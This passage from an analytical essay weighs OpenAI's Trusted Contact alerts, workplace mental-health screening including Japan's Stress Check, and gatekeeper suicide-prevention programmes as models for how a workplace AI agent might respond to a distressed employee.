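OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the recipient to find a private moment, listen, and ask directly about suicide if they are worried. It also advises them to call the emergency services if the danger seems immediate. An alert can still lead to a welfare check, but the person who decides whether to request one knows the user and has probably tried to phone her.

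### Why OpenAI built it

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change substantially as its methods improved. It now claims more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT, so the same share would be about 1.5 million people.

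That weekly share is 15 times the share of the general population who die by suicide in a year, which is 0.01%. Most people who write such things will not die by suicide, even when the software has interpreted their messages correctly. But they have told ChatGPT that something is badly wrong, so it has to respond.

OpenAI was also under legal pressure. heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the parents of a 16-year-old who took his life in April 2025 sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards and had reinforced his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI rejected the accusations and said he had circumvented its safety measures. Other families have also sued. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced protections for teenagers, including alerts to parents. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)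 reported that OpenAI also planned to let people add trusted contacts.

Trusted Contact goes further than showing a helpline number but stops well short of calling the police. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement when they wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. They quote OpenAI's explanation from August 2025 that ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private.

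### Uptake and accuracy

OpenAI has not published how many people have enrolled, how many alerts it has sent, or how many were mistaken, though a spokesperson cited "good adoption" in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about the feature. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told either, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT's voice mode suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI replied that the feature does not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" recommend it to someone who is typing and seems suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before any emergency.

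OpenAI does count some interventions, such as referrals to law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, says regular reports will begin in early 2027. Alerts to trusted contacts would be an obvious addition to those reports.

The closest thing to an independent test of Trusted Contact is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which tested ChatGPT's alerts for parents. The US nonprofit created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held conversations of up to an hour that included explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. These conversations produced no alerts. In tests that ran for weeks, two accounts produced four alerts in total, one of which came three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's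 history than on how serious a message is.

*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI said linking accounts can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the parent. Once accounts are linked, OpenAI has committed to sending alerts within an hour. The testers replied that some of their accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so the linking delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but not all of them.

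Two alerts from 450 prompts is less bad than it sounds, because all the prompts came from one account and a parent who has had one warning about suicide doesn't need many more. The lack of alerts on new accounts is harder to excuse. Trusted Contact may use different thresholds, and nobody has published a comparable test of it.

### False alarms and the reviewers

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 estimates that its software must flag some safe conversations to catch a useful share of the unsafe ones. OpenAI doesn't publish its error rates, so the following example uses invented ones to show how much then depends on the reviewers.

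Suppose a million people have enrolled, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) write something explicit about suicide this week. The software flags 90% of those people and 1% of everyone else. Reviewers then pass on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

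The accuracy of the alerts depends mostly on the reviewers. They also read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were in no danger, each of whom had already seen a warning that ChatGPT may contact someone close to them. A user who gets that warning over a dark joke may stop joking with ChatGPT or stop confiding in it. NDTV raised the same worry about self-censorship when the feature came out.

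Two psychiatrists quoted by NDTV doubted that the system could judge such cases well. Samir Parikh said a therapist knows when and how to involve someone else, and ideally always does so with consent. Nimesh Desai questioned whether an algorithm could capture the nuances of disordered thinking. OpenAI says a trained person reviews every alert, but concedes that no system is perfect. In its sample alert, the company warns the contact that the message may not reflect how the user feels at that moment.

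### What agreeing in advance solves

Samaritans Radar let any follower sign up for alerts about someone, including a bully. With Trusted Contact, the user picks the recipient and can leave out a violent partner or a gossiping friend. She knows that an alert is possible and gets a warning before one goes out. The contact learns that she may be suicidal but doesn't see what she wrote, for example about her marriage.

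Consent also weakens the charge of paternalism, because the user asked for the alert. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's peer support groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

People also disagree about what an AI should do, which is a good reason to ask each of them. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and turned to AI for support. Participants ranked six possible responses to an explicit statement about suicide. Immediately connecting the person to a human came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%, so any single rule would go against many people's wishes.

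Respondents with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred crisis resources or human contact to further conversation with the AI, while those with two or more markers of risk had almost no preference. If people's views shift like this as they become unwell, it is best to offer enrolment while they are well. But Varadarajan and colleagues compared different people at a single point in time, and their question was hypothetical.

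### What it leaves unsolved

Trusted Contact does nothing for people who never enrol, and they may include many of those at greatest risk. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She expects those who have never told anyone to be more reluctant to sign up. In the survey, the most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden others (62.4%). About one participant in six said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some of them may have nobody they would name as a contact.

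A contact who was a good choice can also become a bad one. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of child safety experts' views, notes that a guardian who receives alerts could be the person causing the harm. So could a partner whom an adult named two years ago and has since come to fear. OpenAI allows only one contact, who may be asleep or on a plane. Its sample alert refers to a conversation detected "recently" and gives no time, so a contact who reads it in the morning can't tell whether the crisis was ten minutes ago or last night.

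### Why workplace accounts don't have it

OpenAI offers Trusted Contact on personal accounts but not in shared workspaces, including ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu. It gives no reason for excluding them.

Several reasons seem possible, though all are inferred. The employer is the customer in those accounts and may not want OpenAI's reviewers reading conversations that contain its trade secrets. Workers might feel pressured to enrol. OpenAI may also want to avoid being drawn into employment disputes.

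A worker's protection therefore depends on which account she is using. If Marta has named her sister as her trusted contact on her personal account but writes about suicide in her employer's ChatGPT workspace, her sister will not get an alert. ChatGPT can still respond with care and give Marta a helpline number.

### What a workplace version would need

Above all, the alert must go to someone outside Marta's line of management, because her manager couldn't forget it when writing her next review. Even if she trusts her manager, managers change, and some would feel obliged to tell HR. A sister or a friend has no such conflict. If a user has nobody to name, the alert could go to an occupational health nurse or a counsellor from the employee assistance programme, provided that the nurse or counsellor keeps it from the employer.

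The employer should not be able to see who has enrolled, since either enrolling or declining might look like a sign of illness. It would also have to give up access to the conversation. ChatGPT never shows the chat to the trusted contact, but at work this would do little to protect the user's privacy if compliance staff could open the transcript. An Enterprise employer using Claude Tag very probably can, so a feature like this would require changing how the product stores direct messages or who can retrieve them.

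The reviewers should be outsiders too, for practical reasons as well as privacy. If an employer's 10,000 staff wrote to the agent about suicide as often as ChatGPT users do, about 15 would do so each week. The true figure is probably much lower, because people mostly use a work agent for work. With one worker in ten enrolled, reviewers would see at most one or two real cases a week, plus false alarms. Few companies would staff a night shift for so few cases, but an outside provider serving a hundred employers could.

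Only explicit statements in a direct message should trigger an alert. Marta's midnight posts in Version A shouldn't, because agreeing to an alert about what she tells the agent doesn't give it permission to study her habits. Her remark about the spring review in Version B is too ambiguous.

Before telling anyone else, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact someone themselves and suggests what to say. This part of Trusted Contact needs no enrolment, reviewers or alert. In Version C, a workplace agent could ask Marta whether she would like to tell anyone, and help her write the message. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted, but found no such link for suggestions of professional or crisis support. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, but a workplace agent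 could offer this help now and let Marta decline it.

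## Mental health screening at work and Japan's Stress Check

Employers were looking for distressed workers long before AI agents, usually with questionnaires. Researchers have tested some of these screening programmes in controlled trials, which can show whether people get better after someone notices that they are unwell. Accuracy studies of mood-detecting software can't show this, because they only measure how well the software detects mood.

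### What happens after the questionnaire

*Workplace mental health screening* (Strudwick, Gayed and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the controlled trials for a World Health Organization group writing guidelines on mental health at work. It found eight trials with 2,940 employees, all in high-income countries and half in the Netherlands.

In some trials, workers whose questionnaire answers suggested a problem got feedback and advice, or a referral. In others, they also got treatment that the comparison group couldn't have, such as sessions with a psychologist. The comparison workers usually filled in the questionnaire too, but got no feedback.

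The review measures the effect on symptoms with Cohen's d:

d = (average change in the screened group − average change in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

A negative d means that the screened group improved more, and 0.2 is a small effect. Screening followed by advice had no detectable benefit (d = −0.07, with a plausible range of −0.29 to 0.15). Screening followed by treatment had a small benefit (d = −0.22, with a range of −0.42 to −0.02). If you picked one worker at random from each group in a trial, the worker offered treatment would have improved more than the other about 56% of the time. In trials that offered only advice, the figure would be about 52%.

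These estimates rest on three and four trials respectively, most of the evidence was at high risk of bias, and Strudwick and colleagues have low certainty in both. The two ranges also overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence therefore does not show that advice alone improves workers' mental health, or that treatment works better than advice. A very large trial in the UK military, which the review cites but does not include in its pooled estimates, also found no benefit from screening.

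The one apparent benefit of advice was that workers who received it in two trials had less trouble functioning at work. But in a Dutch meat-processing company, workers in the screening programme were more likely to take long sick leave than those in the comparison group. None of the trials reported data on harms, so the review can't show how often a positive result frightened someone or damaged their reputation.

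The most likely reason for the weak results is that most people don't act on advice. In a trial at a Dutch hospital, 151 nurses and other health staff screened positive and were invited to see the hospital's occupational physician, but only 51 went. Of the 35 who later reported whether they had received any advice, 18 said they had. The same trial offered another group online self-help, and 5% started it.

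An agent that notices Marta's decline and sends her the number of a counselling service is offering roughly the help that workers received in the advice trials. It is probably offering less, since those workers had volunteered answers about their health and many could see a doctor at work. The trials give little reason to expect her to get better as a result.

### A US programme that helped

The most detailed example of success comes from the United States. *Telephone screening, outreach, and care management for depressed workers* (Wang, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested a programme on 604 depressed employees from various large companies. The company that managed their mental health insurance screened them, not their employers.

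It screened in two stages. Strudwick and colleagues report that roughly 378,000 invitations went out by email and post, though some people may have received more than one. Those who replied answered a short questionnaire about distress, and about 8,000 people with high scores and the right insurance were invited to a more specific depression assessment. Screening in two stages helps with the base-rate problem because depression is far more common among people who have already scored high for distress.

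Wang and colleagues then randomly assigned 304 workers to the programme and 300 to usual care. Mental health professionals, acting as care managers, telephoned the people in the programme. They assessed each person, encouraged them to start psychotherapy or medication, checked whether the treatment was continuing, and sent recommendations to their clinicians. Anyone reluctant to see a therapist in person could receive structured cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Nine in ten people in the programme completed the first call.

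NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, gives the results after a year.

| Outcome | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Had specialist treatment during the year | 44% | 33% |
| Symptoms at least halved | 31% | 22% |
| In remission | 26% | 18% |
| Kept their job | 93% | 88% |

Another 34% of the programme group had the telephone therapy. The programme produced about one extra remission for every 12 or 13 people and saved one job for every 20. Its participants also worked about two hours more a week than the others, but performed no better while working. NIMH's *Workplace depression screening outreach and enhanced treatment improves productivity lowers employer costs* puts the gain at about $1,800 per employee per year, against a cost of $100 to $400. About three-quarters of the people in the programme were not in remission after a year.

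Some of the care managers' work was administrative, and if Marta asked, a workplace agent with the right tools could do that part, such as finding a therapist her insurance covers, drafting the email and putting the appointment in her calendar. The rest was clinical, and nobody has tested whether the administrative part helps on its own. The trial also excluded anyone who was suicidal, so its results can't be applied to Version C.

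*Telephone Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Depression and Presenteeism in Workplace*, a Japanese trial of 118 workers with mild symptoms of depression, compared an employee assistance programme alone with the same programme plus eight sessions of telephone therapy. After four months, the average score on a standard depression scale had fallen from about 17 to 11.0 with the therapy and to 15.7 without it. The trial stopped early because too few people joined, and everyone knew who was receiving the therapy. Still, it suggests that how much it helps for an agent to pass on an assistance programme's number depends a lot on what the programme offers.

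Strudwick and colleagues can't tell whether screening added anything to the therapy that followed it. Workers might have done just as well if their employers had offered the therapy to anyone who wanted it. In that case, employers could skip the screening and advertise fast, confidential treatment to everyone.

There seem to be no newer controlled trials of workplace screening, and workers don't appear to be asking for more screening. In an international survey, *Values and preferences related to workplace mental health programs and interventions*, respondents recommended screening less than any other kind of programme and worried most about its stigma.

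### How Japan's Stress Check works

Japan tries to address that worry by giving the results to the worker. Since December 2015, workplaces with 50 or more employees have had to offer their staff a yearly Stress Check. *Effect of the National Stress Check Program on mental health among workers* (Imamura, Asai and colleagues, 2018) explains that the program's main purpose is to prevent illness rather than to screen for mental disorders.

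Employers typically use the Brief Job Stress Questionnaire. According to *Usage of the Brief Job Stress Questionnaire*, the full version has 57 questions covering workload, control over the work, conflict, and support from supervisors, coworkers and family, as well as fatigue, anxiety, depression and physical complaints. Mood-detecting software generally doesn't collect this information about a person's job.

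Each worker receives her own result, and her boss can't see it without her consent. If the result shows high stress, she can ask to see a doctor, and her employer must arrange it. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the employer must then consider the doctor's opinion and change her working arrangements if necessary.

The program's weak point is that workers have to request the interview with a doctor. Only those with high scores are entitled to one, so anyone who asks more or less tells the employer her result. *Implementation and effectiveness of the Stress Check Program* (Tsutsumi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) describes a national survey from the first year. At workplaces with 50 or more staff, 14.2% of those who took the check had high stress, and only 18.6% of these asked to see a doctor. In smaller workplaces, nobody in the survey had asked.

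Of the highly stressed workers who didn't ask for an interview, 36% didn't know what use it would be, 29% felt no need for it and 20% had no time. Privacy concerns were less common. About one in ten didn't want the company to know their results, and a similar share worried that it would find out they had seen a doctor. People may understate such fears in a survey, but an agent that offers Marta a referral should probably start by explaining what would happen at the appointment.

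The accuracy of the high-stress flag depends on what it is meant to detect. In one study that Tsutsumi and colleagues review, 47% of flagged workers were severely distressed according to a second questionnaire. Inoue, Nagata and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting mental health–related sick leave using stress check data*, compared the same kind of flag with sick leave among 22,158 employees of a Japanese corporate group. The flag identified 29 of the 57 people who took at least a month off for their mental health in the following year, but those 29 were only 1.2% of the 2,401 people flagged. The researchers' own model ranked workers by risk more accurately than the flag did, yet at the cut-off where it identified 82.5% of cases, only 0.7% of the workers it flagged took such leave.

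### Group results and small firms

Employers can also combine the answers of a team or department to find where work is causing stress. The law encourages this but doesn't require it. If a group has fewer than ten members, the employer normally can't see the group's results unless every member agrees.

Mishiba (2022), who helped design the scheme, regards better workplaces as its ultimate purpose. His paper, *The background and current state of implementing a legal system*, finds that employers often do the group analysis but rarely make effective changes. According to a 2024 draft report from a labour ministry review panel, 62% of workplaces with 50 or more staff had analysed group results and about half had used them. Among workplaces that made no changes, three in ten said they couldn't work out each department's problems from the results, which was the most common reason. In the first-year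 survey, only 3.3% of the workers who took the check said their working environment had improved.

Parliament extended the duty to workplaces with fewer than 50 employees in 2025, and the ministry's June 2026 leaflet gives the starting date as 1 April 2028. Small firms had been exempt mainly because they don't have to appoint an occupational physician and the government doubted that they could keep results private. The panel now thinks they can if they hire an outside provider, but in a firm of six people, colleagues will still notice who takes time off to see the doctor. Providers it surveyed charged between a few hundred and about a thousand yen per worker for the check, and regional health centres offer the doctor's interview free.

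### Whether the Stress Check has helped

The ministry's panel concluded that the programme works when employers also improve the workplace. In one study it cites, Imamura and colleagues surveyed 2,492 workers when the programme began and again a year later. Among the 1,009 who had taken the Stress Check survey but seen no improvement at work, distress changed no more than among the 1,342 who had experienced neither. Among the 65 who had experienced both, distress fell from 29.7 to 28.2 on a scale from 15 to 60.

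This support is weak because the fall is small (d = −0.14) and the overall comparison of the four groups was not significant. Workers themselves reported whether their workplace had improved, and someone who feels better may be more likely to say that it has. Another 76 people reported improvements without having taken the survey, and their distress didn't change. Imamura and colleagues suggest that improvements may work better when they are based on workers' own answers. That is possible, but the two groups are too small to tell.

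*The Effects of a Workplace Mental Health Screening Program* (Kawamura, 2025) uses a stronger design based on the 50-employee threshold. It compares how outcomes changed after the law at workplaces that had been above the threshold in 2014 and at smaller ones. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any new gap between them is the effect of the duty to offer the check.

The Stress Check requirement raised the share of workplaces offering checks by 39 percentage points in the first year and by more than 50 points in later years. Visits to workplace doctors rose slightly, and employers made more use of the results. But Kawamura found no observable effect on the stress workers reported, or on how many took leave or quit because of mental illness. He suspects that the workers who ask to see the doctor tend to be health-conscious people at low risk. He calls the research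 "highly preliminary" and notes that absences due to mental illness are rare, which makes small benefits hard to detect. The analysis also left out firms with 100 or more employees, which may have more staff and money to act on the results.

Japan paid workers' compensation for 472 cases of mental disorder in fiscal 2015 and a record 1,055 in fiscal 2024, according to the Nara Labour Bureau. The total also depends on how many people file claims and how officials judge them, so the increase doesn't show that the Stress Check failed.

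### The objection that the work is the problem

Critics can object that screening, like mood detection, makes a badly run workplace look like a group of unwell individuals. Japan's history gives the objection some force. About ten years ago, a young employee of the advertising agency Dentsu killed herself. Her death was linked to overwork and helped bring about reforms to working hours. Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026) reports that the government is now discussing whether to relax the rules on hours. Japan could offer a Stress Check to nearly every employee while letting them work longer.

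*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (2026) reviewed 27 studies that followed workers over time or compared people who had died with others. In the table, a relative risk of 2 means twice the risk of suicide.

| Condition | Relative risk of suicide | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 2.27 | 1.12 to 4.61 |
| Workplace bullying | 1.78 | 1.16 to 2.73 |
| Job insecurity | 1.64 | 1.36 to 1.96 |
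| Job strain (high demands with little control) | 1.32 | 1.29 to 1.36 |
| Part-time work | 1.21 | 1.12 to 1.30 |

The reviewers had moderate certainty about job loss and low certainty about job insecurity. For the rest, their certainty was very low or they could not rate it. Some of these links may exist because depression can cause a person to lose her job or find the same workload harder to bear.

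Improving jobs wouldn't prevent many suicides at a single employer. Suppose a fifth of its 10,000 staff have high-strain jobs, and that the strain causes the extra risk. Removing all the strain would prevent about 6% of suicides. At the rate used earlier for a workforce this size, one suicide a year, that is about one death prevented every 17 years. The better reason to improve jobs is to help the far larger number of people who are exhausted or miserable.

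The figure for job loss matters more to a workplace agent because, if the agent reports Marta to her manager and she loses her job as a result, the agent has exposed her to the risk factor in the table with the strongest evidence.

But the evidence for changing the work is not much stronger than the evidence for screening. *Systematic review update of organisational-level mental health promotion interventions* (Pashoja, Giovanis and colleagues, 2026) found only six recent controlled trials in healthcare, construction and remote work. All four healthcare trials reported an improvement in at least one of burnout, depression or stress, which is a fairly easy standard to meet when a trial measures several outcomes. In construction, stress was lower after 12 months but not after 24. In the one trial of remote workers, positive feelings increased. Pashoja and colleagues say this is too little evidence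 to identify general trends.

So the objection doesn't show that employers should stop helping individuals and reorganise the work instead. Its strongest point is about what to blame, since in Version A six weeks of midnight posts and missed deadlines are weak evidence that Marta is ill but quite good evidence that something is wrong with the schedule.

### Reporting the workload without naming the worker

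An agent could act on that evidence without judging anyone's state of mind. It might tell the team that people had posted after midnight on 22 of the past 30 working days, and that five of the seven missed deadlines belonged to one project. These facts about the work would be true whether Marta was depressed or had a client in Singapore, and reporting them could help a colleague who hides her distress well.

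An agent's report might also be more useful than a stress score. Japanese employers struggled to identify specific problems from their group results, whereas an agent that reads the project tracker can see which project is late and which client keeps changing the brief. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers would act on such a report.

Keeping it anonymous would be difficult. Marta's team has ten members, the minimum for group results in Japan, but the average for a group that small can still reveal one person's score. Suppose the team's average stress score is 32, and it drops to 30 when one person leaves and everyone else's score stays the same. The person who left must have scored 10 × 32 − 9 × 30, or 50. Workload figures are even easier to trace, because anyone in the channel can scroll up and see who was posting at 1am.

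The agent could therefore report by project instead of by person, combine several teams, and leave out any figure that comes mostly from one worker. If the whole team is working past midnight, the report can help Marta without singling her out. But if she is the only one, the agent has nothing it can safely report, because the figure would come mostly from her.

If the report goes only to the manager, it could become another way of checking who works hardest, and such monitoring tends to increase stress. Sending it to the manager and the rest of the team at the same time would let the people who do the work explain the numbers. The ministry's panel heard that group analysis without follow-up can make things worse by making managers nervous, so an employer should decide who will respond to the reports before turning them on.

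A workload report can't help someone whose distress comes from a divorce or a bereavement. It also can't help Marta in Version C, because she needs a reply that evening.

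## Coworkers trained to notice and respond

The US Air Force, the Montreal police and Australia's construction industry have each trained ordinary staff to notice when a colleague is struggling, ask about it and help them reach professional care. Suicide researchers use the term "gatekeeper" for a non-clinician trained to respond to signs of suicide risk in this way. An agent that spoke to Marta would be attempting much the same job.

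Evaluations of all three programmes report fewer suicides. But each programme changed several things at once, and nobody assigned workers to them at random, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the trained colleagues caused.

### The US Air Force

The Air Force launched its suicide prevention programme in 1997 on the premise that people at risk show early warning signs. According to NIMH's *Air Force Suicide Prevention Program Reduces Suicide Rate*, the programme teaches commanders how and when to seek mental health care for their troops, and trains all military and civilian personnel in suicide prevention. Leaders also try to remove the stigma of asking for help. Anyone under investigation for a legal problem is supposed to get a suicide risk assessment, regardless of their mood.

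*Risk of suicide and related adverse outcomes* (2003) compared the years 1990 to 1996 with 1997 to 2002 and found that the risk of suicide was 33% lower after the programme began. The study covered 5.26 million personnel, or about 400,000 a year, so chance is not the main worry. The larger concern is that other changes over the period may explain the drop, because the study compared the Air Force only with its own past.

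Family violence, accidental deaths and homicide also fell, by 18% to 54%. The researchers had expected this, because these problems share risk factors with suicide, and they took it as further evidence that the programme was responsible. But I would expect the same pattern if the whole country was becoming safer, and homicide fell sharply across the United States in the 1990s. The Air Force also shrank during that decade, which may have changed who was serving.

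A longer study by Kerry Knox and colleagues, which NIMH summarises, followed the suicide rate up to 2008. The rate averaged three per 100,000 per quarter before the programme and two afterwards (roughly 12 and 8 a year), but it jumped in the third quarter of 2004. The researchers suggest that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left less time for the programme, and conclude that it can't sustain itself through "inherent momentum".

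They may be right, but the explanation makes the programme hard to test. If a fall in suicides is taken as evidence that the programme works, and a rise as evidence that people have stopped following it, no suicide rate could count against it. To test it, someone would have to measure how well each base was following the programme without looking at its suicide rate.

The improvement did not last. *The Airman's Edge Project* reports that the suicide rate among active-duty Air Force personnel rose from 9.1 per 100,000 in 2001 to 20.5 in 2015, well above the level before the programme. Suicide rose in every branch of the US military over much of that period, so the causes extended beyond the Air Force, and the programme was not enough to offset them.

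### Together for Life in Montreal

The Montreal police programme is smaller and has a better comparison group. *Effects of a Comprehensive Police Suicide Prevention Program* (Mishara and Martin, 2012) describes its four parts. All officers attended a half-day session on suicide and how to help a colleague. Supervisors and union representatives spent a full day with psychologists. Volunteer officers ran a telephone helpline, and a publicity campaign put posters in every unit.

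In practice, supervisors did much of the noticing and responding. Most already knew before the course that a change in behaviour could be a warning sign. They mainly learned to look for physical symptoms, such as weight loss and poor sleep, which 24% mentioned before the training and 83% afterwards. An agent reading a chat channel can't see that someone has lost weight, but it might see that they are posting at 3am.

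Three years later, 119 of 197 trained supervisors returned a questionnaire, and 51 of them had stepped in to help an officer in crisis. Of those 51, 82% had referred the officer to the police counselling service and 69% had adjusted the officer's work. In 11 of their 89 interventions, they took away the officer's service weapon as a precaution.

The supervisors reported that officers followed their advice in 92% of cases. In the Dutch hospital screening trial, only about a third of the staff invited to see a doctor went. A suggestion from someone you know may be more persuasive than an invitation, though a suggestion from your sergeant is harder to refuse. Supervisors whose efforts had gone badly may also have been less willing to fill in the form.

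The police helpline received only 46 calls in almost three years, although nearly everyone on the force knew about it. Employers who plan to have an agent post a helpline number should probably expect similarly low use.

The table shows deaths by suicide and yearly rates per 100,000 officers. The last row comes from Mishara and Fortin's *Long-Term Effects of a Comprehensive Police Suicide Prevention Program*.

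| Period | Montreal deaths | Montreal rate | Other Quebec police deaths | Other Quebec police rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme, 1986–1996 | 14 | 30.5 | 29 | 26.0 |
| 1997–2008 | 4 | 6.4 | 32 | 29.0 |
| 2009–2018 | 5 | 11.1 | 16 | 15.5 |

At the old rate, Montreal's police would have had about 19 suicides in the programme's first 12 years instead of four. The rate among police elsewhere in the province did not fall. This is the most impressive result of the three programmes, and it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But four deaths is a very small number to draw conclusions from, since four more would have doubled the rate.

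The evidence from the second decade is less clear. The suicide rate in the other forces nearly halved, although none had a programme as comprehensive as Montreal's. Mishara and Fortin point out that those forces all offered counselling and that police training in Quebec had begun to cover mental health, so Montreal's ideas may have spread. Police suicides may also have been falling for unrelated reasons.

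They report that Montreal's rate was still significantly lower in those years (p = .006), but that can't be right given their numbers. Montreal had five deaths in a force of about 4,500, and the comparison group had 16 among about 10,300 officers. A gap this large would appear by chance more than half the time. The difference over the full 22 years is statistically significant, but it comes almost entirely from the first 12.

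Other explanations are possible. Women, who have a lower suicide rate in the general population, rose from 22% to 33% of the Montreal force, and Mishara and Fortin had no matching figures for the other forces. But the Montreal force was also getting older, which should have pushed suicides up. Martin and Fortin both worked for the police service whose programme they were evaluating.

Nobody can say which part of the programme mattered. Mishara and Martin suspect that the parts worked in combination, and that in a small, closed workplace the training changed how officers thought it was acceptable to deal with a crisis. If so, copying one part, with or without an AI, might achieve very little.

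### MATES in Construction

MATES began on Queensland building sites in 2008, backed by unions and employers. It has the clearest division of labour of the three programmes, as *Understanding the Barriers and Pathways to Male Help-Seeking and Help-Offering* sets out.

1. Everyone on a site attends a one-hour session on what it looks like when a workmate is struggling and how to connect him to help.
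2. Workers who want to do more tick a box on their training card. They get four hours of training and become Connectors, who talk to people at risk and put them in touch with professionals.
3. Key people on the site, such as supervisors, safety representatives and first-aiders, take a 16-hour course in making a safety plan with someone who is suicidal.

Connectors don't have to manage alone. In *Mates in construction suicide prevention program*, Martin, Swannell and colleagues describe support from outreach staff, case managers, online counselling and a 24-hour telephone line.

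The effect of MATES in Construction on suicide is much less certain than the effect in Montreal. *Effectiveness of the Australian MATES in Construction Suicide Prevention Program*, a systematic review, found two studies comparing Queensland's construction industry in the five years before MATES with the five years after. In one, the suicide rate fell from 28.9 to 26.7 per 100,000 while the rate among other employed men rose slightly. The fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.386).

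The other study estimated a 9.6% reduction in risk, with a range of 9.1% to 10.0%. That range is far too narrow, because measuring a change in suicide risk so precisely would require data on hundreds of thousands of deaths, and one study of the industry counted 426. Both studies found a similar, modest fall, but only one gave a realistic range. Estimates that MATES saves several dollars for every dollar spent depend on the fall being real and on MATES having caused it.

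A third study covered the whole country from 2001 to 2019. Suicide rates fell by 3% a year among male construction workers (about 42% over the 18 years) and by 1.5% a year among other employed men (about 24%). But the period starts seven years before MATES did, and the researchers attributed the national trends mostly to initiatives for the general population. The rate among construction workers also had further to fall, and it is still 25.7 per 100,000, against 14.3 for other employed men, according to HVAC&R News' *Report highlights trends in construction worker suicide rates*.

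There is better evidence that MATES changes attitudes. According to *The role of social identity in a suicide prevention programme*, workers who have taken part know more about suicide prevention, are more willing to help and attach less stigma to mental illness.

### Why nearly every evaluation looks good

*Workplace interventions to prevent suicide* (Hallett, Rees and colleagues, 2024) found 36 workplace programmes, mostly in the military, healthcare, construction and the emergency services. Only ten studies looked at suicide rates. Nine found a fall, which was statistically significant in seven. The exception was a study of the South African police, where regions that held more prevention workshops did not have fewer suicides.

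I would not read nine out of ten as overwhelming evidence. Hallett and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, which is normal for a scoping review. Most of the studies compared an organisation with its own past. Employers tend to start a prevention programme after an unusually high number of deaths, and the number usually falls afterwards whatever they do. They are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

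The only element that all the successful programmes shared was education, either about one's own mental health or about signs of distress in others. Hallett and colleagues could not tell what else a programme needs.

They also report that there have been no randomised trials of workplace suicide prevention, but Wyman, Pisani and colleagues (2020) had already published one in *Effect of the Wingman-Connect Upstream Suicide Prevention Program for Air Force Personnel*, and *MATES in Manufacturing* is another. Trials can seldom show whether a programme prevents deaths, because suicides are rare. At the Australian rate, researchers should expect two or three suicides in a year among 10,000 untrained construction workers, even if they train another 10,000 for comparison. They have to measure something more common, such as symptoms or willingness to seek help.

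The same arithmetic applies to a single employer. A company with 10,000 staff that averages one suicide a year would have none in more than a third of years. If it introduced a programme that prevented a third of suicides, it would need about 120 years of records from before the programme and another 120 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Any company that says its new training or agent has reduced suicides among its staff almost certainly can't know that.

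*Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a systematic review of evidence from outside the workplace, found that randomised trials showed no significant effect on suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts.

### Mental Health First Aid

Office employers are more likely to buy Mental Health First Aid, a course that teaches people to recognise mental illness, offer initial support and encourage those affected to get help. It covers distress in general, so it is more relevant to most of what an agent would come across.

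*Systematic review and meta-analysis of Mental Health First Aid training* (Morgan, Ross and Reavley, 2018) pooled 18 controlled trials and found that the training increased trainees' knowledge of mental illness and their confidence about helping. It was unclear whether the people they helped were any better off.

Richardson and colleagues (2023) examined that second question in a Cochrane review, *Mental Health First Aid as a tool for improving mental health and well-being*, which covered 21 trials in workplaces, schools and other communities. They could not draw a conclusion either way, because the evidence was poor and many trials were too small to detect a difference.

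An employer that trains a tenth of its staff can be fairly sure that those employees will become more confident, though it has to assume that their colleagues will benefit. I think that assumption is enough to justify a voluntary course that takes a day or two, but it would be a weak argument for something intrusive.

### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Gatekeeper courses teach people to ask directly about suicide, which many would not otherwise think of doing. In Montreal, 20% of supervisors mentioned direct questions about suicide before their training, and 39% did afterwards. People often fear that asking will put the idea into someone's head.

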